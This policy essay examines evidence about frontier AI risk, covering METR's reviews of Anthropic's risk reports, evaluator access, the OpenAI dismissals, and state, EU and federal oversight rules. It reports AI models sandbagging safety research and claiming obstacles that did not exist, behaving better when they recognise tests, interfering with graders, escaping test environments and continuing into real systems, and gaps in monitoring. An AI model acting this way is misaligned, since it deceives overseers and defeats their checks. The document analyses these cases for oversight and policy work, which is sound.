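Access to the code or the model's weights isn't always necessary, though. The paper argues that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can put enough questions to a model and see the relevant user logs may learn as much as one who can examine its internal workings. Courts could then protect real trade secrets more often while still giving claimants evidence they can use.

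### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by writing long assessments of its own models' risks and inviting outsiders to criticise them. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, or the risk that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low.

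It built the argument from eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive kinds of misalignment. Separating the claims helps a reviewer, who can accept one and reject another.

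On 20 October, the evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did not have the access to systems and staff that Anthropic gave another METR team that month. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback and said that none altered its conclusions.

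METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

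The difference in reasoning matters more than the shared conclusion. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable model with similar training might be safe too. If it is safe because it can't do serious damage, each improvement in capability weakens the case for its safety. Given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, an argument from limited capability that held in July could fail fairly soon.

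The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Some of these examples may have been too sensitive to publish, for instance if they showed attackers how to avoid detection. But leaving them out made the public version more reassuring than the full one.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Its report had already conceded some of METR's points, listing among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believed and might recognise tests more often. Six days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.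 Lawyers list as many risks as they can in such filings, so a warning that something *could* go wrong is weak evidence. A statement that monitoring has gaps is stronger evidence, because it describes the present and a company has little to gain from inventing it.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that a model would deliberately undermine its users' work. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the section of Anthropic's February report on AI that speeds up research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the corresponding section of the August report.

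| Review | What METR worked from | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | The unredacted report, other internal material and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic mostly presented its evidence clearly, but more analysis would help in places |
| May, automated research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
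| October, misalignment | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, automated research | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In the May case, Anthropic based its finding about what its model could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but 16 is a small sample, and their employer's success depends partly on the answer.

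None of the four reviews overturned Anthropic's view that the risk was low. METR mostly disputed how strongly the evidence supported that view. This criticism is useful to a policymaker because a low risk estimate needs more testing if the evidence for it is weak.

The preparation for a review can be valuable too, as when Anthropic noticed its fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

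### Who lets the evaluator in

METR later worked at Anthropic on better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

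METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms affect what a reader can infer when an evaluator publishes nothing. In the lowest tier, the evaluator may have found nothing, or Anthropic may have refused permission to publish. In the top tier, Anthropic has given up its veto and can only request redactions in defined categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can describe the kind of information removed and object publicly if it thinks Anthropic was wrong to remove it, so readers at least know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters.

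An earlier exercise offered less of this protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped both the process and its claims. The pilot also let companies withdraw silently, so the public can't tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part, just as it can't tell the 9 from the untested developers.

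METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A developer that dislikes a report can still decline to invite METR back.

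The field is also small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its policy to require researchers in that position to step aside. None of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

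Such ties could make an evaluator too lenient, but evaluators may also be biased in the other direction. Many people join evaluation groups because they already believe advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and donors who share that belief may fund the work. People who doubt the danger therefore have as much reason as worried regulators to want to see METR's data.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the bank supervisors who work permanently inside large banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor home.

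Independence also doesn't guarantee that others can check the result. Mother Jones contrasts METR's heavily redacted November report with research that OpenAI published about itself later the same month. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer, but it released richer data. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in its rate of progress, while METR had found that Anthropic's rate roughly doubled. The gap may reflect a real difference between the companies. Readers should probably not fully trust either an independent report with the key evidence removed or a self-interested one with the data attached, and should ask for research that combines METR's access with OpenAI's openness.

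### Tests that stop measuring what they should

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead even an honest developer and an independent evaluator. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of tests. If its successor behaves no better in real tasks but recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the developer could sincerely but wrongly report that the new model is five times safer.

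Anthropic reports in its filing that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and that AI systems it uses to assess other models have also misbehaved. Developers now rely on AI for much of the work that produces safety evidence, so a flaw in one model can distort the evidence about the next.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz describes a problem OpenAI found when it gave the model safety research to do. The model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. Researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as work to improve AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. In most of the original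 sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it more likely that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly than that it was attempting sabotage. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Either way, people relying on a model's work may mistake a safety test it quietly did badly for one that found no problem.

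Scores can also become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving them, an effect often called Goodhart's law. In an example from Anthropic, reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a test counts how often a model refuses questions about suicide. A model that refuses all of them gets a perfect score but fails people who need help. Anthropic also warned that results can change with details as minor as the order of the answer options. A developer can try several versions of a test and publish the best result without stating anything false.

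Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the discussion about auditing has run ahead of the science, because an auditor can't verify a claim that nobody knows how to test. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on those tests. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

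Her point is strongest for claims about what a model would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Auditors can already check simpler claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it said it did, whether it left out any results, and what share of its agents' activity it monitors. Developers can make the harder claims somewhat easier to check by keeping some tests secret from the teams that train the model, and by comparing test results with records of real work.

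### When officials rely on the industry

A regulator that gets most of its facts from the companies it supervises may come to see the problem as they do, even if no company lies to it or offers its officials jobs. This is one form of information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes another form, in which companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than officials or the public can process. A 186-page risk report is much better than no report, but a small agency that received one from every developer might have time to read only the summaries.

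A regulator can also be misled by statements that are true but selective. If a developer runs 20 tests and describes the 15 that went well, an official who checks those 15 descriptions will find them accurate. The official needs a list of every test run, or some other source, to discover the other five.

Anthropic's explanation of its cybersecurity incidents shows how a partial account can reach lawmakers. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty test setup, not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals, but later backed away from this interpretation. Anthropic reported that the outside company that built the tests had left them connected to the internet by mistake, while telling Claude that it was in a simulation. That fault explains how the model could reach real systems but doesn't explain why it kept going once it had. Congressional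 staff couldn't have settled the matter because they had no transcripts.

The letter appears on a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the letter could have been handled better. The list also includes a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and Anthropic knows a great deal about AI, but legislators can then receive both the facts about a problem and a proposed solution from the same interested party.

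The best protection against unreliable evidence from a developer is a second source that doesn't depend on the developer. Government testers provide one for capabilities, and victims or deployers may provide one for harm. The people who work at a company are often the only other source on what happens inside it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, on which METR had published a detailed report in late August.

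Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

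OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, as Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. After they published their letter, OpenAI added that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, in a statement carried in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that it had never fired anyone for that and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors and said it was finalising the contracts.

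The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and an employer may have good reasons to keep such details private. The researchers' account of what OpenAI told them rests on conversations that nobody else has described. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. An independent investigator could read the messages and report whether they broke a clear rule, without revealing the secrets in them.

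The dismissals could weaken later evidence even if they were justified. An engineer questioned by METR now has to consider whether a helpful answer might get her fired. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and showing the evaluators the rule. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is a start, although nobody has yet tested it with a disclosure that badly embarrassed the company.

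David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned at about the same time and argued publicly that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes his essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thought new rules would not be enough unless the companies' culture changed too. His criticism doesn't show that any particular report was false, but unlike most of OpenAI's critics, he had seen how the company produced its safety reports.

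### What developers can reasonably ask for

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Publishing instructions for getting round a safeguard would help attackers, and users' conversations deserve privacy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions to METR's November report, called them a trade-off that the company was still reassessing. Outsiders should be more suspicious when a developer withholds only bad news, or won't show the material even to someone who has agreed to protect it.

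Developers also need some protection from being penalised for candour. Suppose one developer searches all its records and reports 20 incidents, while another barely looks and reports two. A newspaper that ranks companies by reported incidents will punish the first for its honesty, and the second will learn not to look. OpenAI voluntarily published the finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, even though it looked terrible. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists alarming facts that Anthropic volunteered in August, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Regulators who want more voluntary disclosure should judge developers partly on how hard they search and how quickly they fix what they find.

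An admission that hurts the developer making it is usually easier to believe than a reassurance. But the developer may not have admitted everything, and it can also gain from alarming findings if they make its model sound powerful.

Governments deserve the same scrutiny. AISI's decision to allow internet access contributed to its July incident, and Anthropic described that setting as standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI disclosed its mistakes within a week, but a less independent government body might have blamed the model alone.

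Officials also pick the evidence that suits them. In July 2025, AISI criticised research on "scheming", or whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating its results. Much of the press coverage of one well-known experiment, in which a model resorted to blackmail, did not mention that researchers at Anthropic had closed off the model's other options. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took AISI's criticism as proof that such tests were designed to grab headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. AISI had argued only that the tests needed better methods. Its criticism was credible partly because AISI exists to study the dangers of AI and had little to gain from finding that some of the evidence for them was weak.

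## Who is obliged to produce evidence

The party best placed to gather a piece of evidence often has no duty to do so. In early 2023, users found that Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened them. Microsoft was well placed to explain why, but a report on the cause would not have helped its public image. It fixed the problem and never published one, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

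Who pays for evidence is a separate question from who gathers it and who must produce it. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a triage model harms patients. The hospital can best find out, because it can follow patients after they leave. The law could still oblige the developer to deliver the study, since the developer profits from the model, and the developer could pay the hospital to carry it out. Medicines regulators do something similar when they approve a drug on condition that its maker funds further studies, which hospitals then run.

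### The dispute over missing evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get. A government that waits for proof of danger before demanding developers' records could wait indefinitely if the proof is in those records.

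Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

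They also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards making AI look safe. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, so they study openly hostile statements about a group more than subtler bias. Past success is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

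Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, none of which requires a government to decide first which AI risks are real.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of advanced models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
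| Use of those documents | Full versions for the authorities and redacted ones for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Other sources and safeguards | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Nine of the 15 goals are duties to write something down. Casper and colleagues point out that without such duties, companies have a reason not to record dangers. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit. With a duty to document, a gap in the file could also count against the company. If courts can also compare developers' files, a developer with much thinner documents than its competitors will look careless. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed let courts make this comparison. The European Union had fully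 adopted nine of the goals, and the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, which was to have a government institute.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Both groups cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The later article also lists its authors' industry ties. Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 version for not disclosing the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

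Some differences remain. Casper and colleagues would let regulators compel risk assessments, including independent ones, whereas Bommasani's group would compel disclosure but only encourage testing. Bommasani's group also puts more weight on marginal risk, the extra danger from AI compared with what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. Casper and colleagues don't object to studying marginal risk, but note that any forecast of it will be partly speculative.

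Casper and colleagues seem right about timing, because a government that delays requiring developers to keep records can't recover the missing ones later. But their plan doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the evidence. Bommasani's group suggests "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides in advance how it would respond to particular findings. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it did.

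Companies may also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Their reply addresses the fear of regulation fairly well but not the fear of lawsuits, because a company's own documents can cost it money in a lawsuit even if no new rule follows.

### No data, no market

A legislator who wanted to put the strongest possible duty on AI developers could copy European chemicals law. Under the REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply data on its hazards. The article that sets out this rule is titled "No data, no market". The data requirements grow with volume and are far greater at 1,000 tonnes a year than at one.

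Under the earlier rules, companies could keep selling the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981, mostly without new tests. Officials had to identify the ones that worried them, and they selected only 141 for full risk assessments. Producers therefore benefited when data was missing. Under REACH, a producer that doesn't know whether its chemical is safe now has to find out before selling it.

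An equivalent rule for AI would ban developers from releasing a system without supplying test results. It would combine Casper and colleagues' two categories, since the duty to supply results is a process rule and the ban on releasing a system without them is a substantive one. It would also remove the advantage developers gain from not testing when a law only requires them to report whatever results they have.

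REACH covers manufacture as well as sale. A company that makes a chemical and uses it only in its own factory usually still has to register it, though lighter rules apply to some substances that it consumes in making others. A company that wants an exemption to use larger quantities in product development has to notify the European Chemicals Agency, so the agency has a record of exempt uses too. AI laws mostly lack equivalent requirements for models that a developer uses only in-house.

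The comparison is weaker in other respects. A chemical's toxicity doesn't change after registration, but a model's abilities can change whenever its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools. Chemists also have standard tests for many hazards, while AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A law requiring a test that measured the wrong thing would cost developers money and give the public only false confidence. Mandatory testing would therefore work better for hacking and biological misuse, where the tests are more mature, than for misaligned goals.

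Even in chemicals, a duty to supply data has not guaranteed good data. German federal agencies found that many registrations for the highest-volume chemicals lacked required information, and the EU later required its agency to check at least 20% of registrations, up from 5%.

### Small firms and large ones

A common objection to reporting duties is that they burden small firms and protect large ones from competition. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and legal advice, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. The small company might give up or sell itself to the large one, so the large one could welcome the rule.

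Casper and colleagues reply that documentation burdens developers far less than bans do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. This is a good answer for those three companies, but the objection is about start-ups that have made no such promises and have no compliance staff.

Thresholds are a better answer. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only if they also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The $5 million in the example would be 1% of that revenue. Sharing costs is another partial remedy. Under REACH, companies that register the same chemical share their data and the cost of the tests. AI developers' models differ too much for them to share results, but they could share the cost of designing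 tests.

A computing threshold can also miss capable models as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and its developer would not have to give the state any evidence. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses this possibility, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

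Casper and colleagues accept computing power or cost as thresholds for process rules, because at worst some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such thresholds absolutely and wants a set procedure for updating them. California has only a weak version of that procedure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature has to act on them.

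### What current arrangements require

The table compares three laws and a voluntary accord as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out incident reports, which all three laws require.

| Arrangement | Status | What developers report, and to whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, to the public; summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
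| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, plus registration, with reports going to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No independent checker | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Summaries of training data, to the public; technical documents and, for the most capable models, risk reports, to the AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
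| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Findings about the company's own controls, to a committee of its board | An outside auditor | None |

### Trust, and sometimes verify

SB 53 developed from a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for an approach grounded in evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which Bommasani was a lead writer, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them decide how to manage the risks, requires them to disclose what they decide, and checks whether their disclosures are true.

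California's SB 53 mostly relies on trusting developers. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about following that framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to detect false statements, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 1047 originally included third-party audits, but legislators left them out of SB 53.

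The penalty is also small relative to the companies' revenue. A company that takes in $50 billion a year makes $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $1.5 billion.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it generates evidence about risks while deferring most decisions about how to respond. They argue that early choices will shape California's approach for years. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports to prioritise. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents,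 and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

They also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. So far, that is more the aim than what the law does. Verification takes access and trained staff, and SB 53 gives the state only summaries of companies' internal risk assessments. Some contributors have since changed jobs. One writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser to the study works at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives developers' reports. These moves show how few people there are to staff all sides of this system, though they don't discredit the study.

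AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework at least gives the state a promise to enforce, but this works less well if the company promises little. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, and since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, the law may discourage precision.

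On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in the first big test of the state's powers. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he based the case on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case does not seem to involve SB 53, which probably didn't fit because its definition of loss of control requires death or injury. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

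Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. This count comes from the company's own reports and does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta thus seems to have learned more about OpenAI's tests through his general power to investigate than the transparency law had required the company to disclose. But he knew to ask only because OpenAI had made the break-in public in July.

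California has begun to add independent verification. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor, though an audit can reduce a company's legal liability (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring the two laws into effect sooner and to consider whether approved organisations should verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file.

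The recommendations that followed on 18 November go much further. The state would set the minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model. None of this is law yet, and the legislature does not return until 7 December, as Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

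Some developers support part of the change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which is when its own agents had escaped. A company that has already paid for such monitoring loses little if the law requires its competitors to pay for it too, but the proposal would still be useful.

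Other states have adapted the California model. New York will require large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. If both laws survive, policymakers can compare what each state learns from roughly the same companies, with and without a required audit.

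### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines. Developers' duties had begun a year earlier. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate.

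The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

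The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying. The law requires companies to publish this summary, so the office could spot a missing one without inside information.

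Fines may matter less than their size suggests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

The office's main weakness is its small size. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). They could read documents from a few dozen companies but hardly test every new model in depth. The office also depends on others to tell it about problems. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026). However,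 the office did not yet have its new powers when the break-in happened.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: measures to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that makes sure the measures work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports and has problems fixed.

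Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only a start, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord's text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

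The accord could improve safety inside the companies, because a board that receives an auditor's findings can no longer claim it was unaware of them. It does much less for outsiders, because the audit reports go to each company's own board. All six companies could keep all their promises without giving the government or the public any new information. The simplest improvement would be to send the government a confidential copy of each report.

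### Models that regulators have not heard of

When a developer releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns that it exists without asking the developer. A model that stays inside the company gets none of this outside attention. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, January 2026) compares how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's rules and a proposed federal law would treat such models.

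Suppose that a developer trains a model called Heron, never sells it, and uses it to write code for its next model. A regulator that wanted Heron's test results would face a circular problem, because it often can't compel a developer to provide the facts that show whether the law applies until it has shown that the law applies. In practice, the regulator wouldn't even get that far, because it has to state what a request is for and it doesn't know that Heron exists.

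The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contains strong powers that could fail when a company uses a model only internally. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights. It would also ban companies from deploying models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving somebody outside the company access. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the law, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

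Under New York's registration duty, the state will know which companies it can question but not which models they have. If its powers allow, it could ask each registered company to list every model above a certain size, but the list would depend on the company's honesty and would be out of date after the next training run. Requiring companies to notify the regulator whenever a training run passes a set amount of computing power would work better, because the regulator wouldn't have to guess when to ask.

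California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks it creates and send the state a summary every quarter. Both laws also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term. Heron might count as extensively used once ten engineers rely on it, or only once a thousand do.

The companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose between the regular reports. Suppose a developer discloses only changes that improve a model's performance on a dangerous task by at least 10%, and then makes ten changes that each improve it by 8%. Performance more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16) without any disclosure. The quarterly summary might eventually reveal this, but it contains the company's conclusions, not the test results behind them.

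European law probably also covers most internal models, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. But under the code of practice, companies submit detailed model reports when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's procedures.

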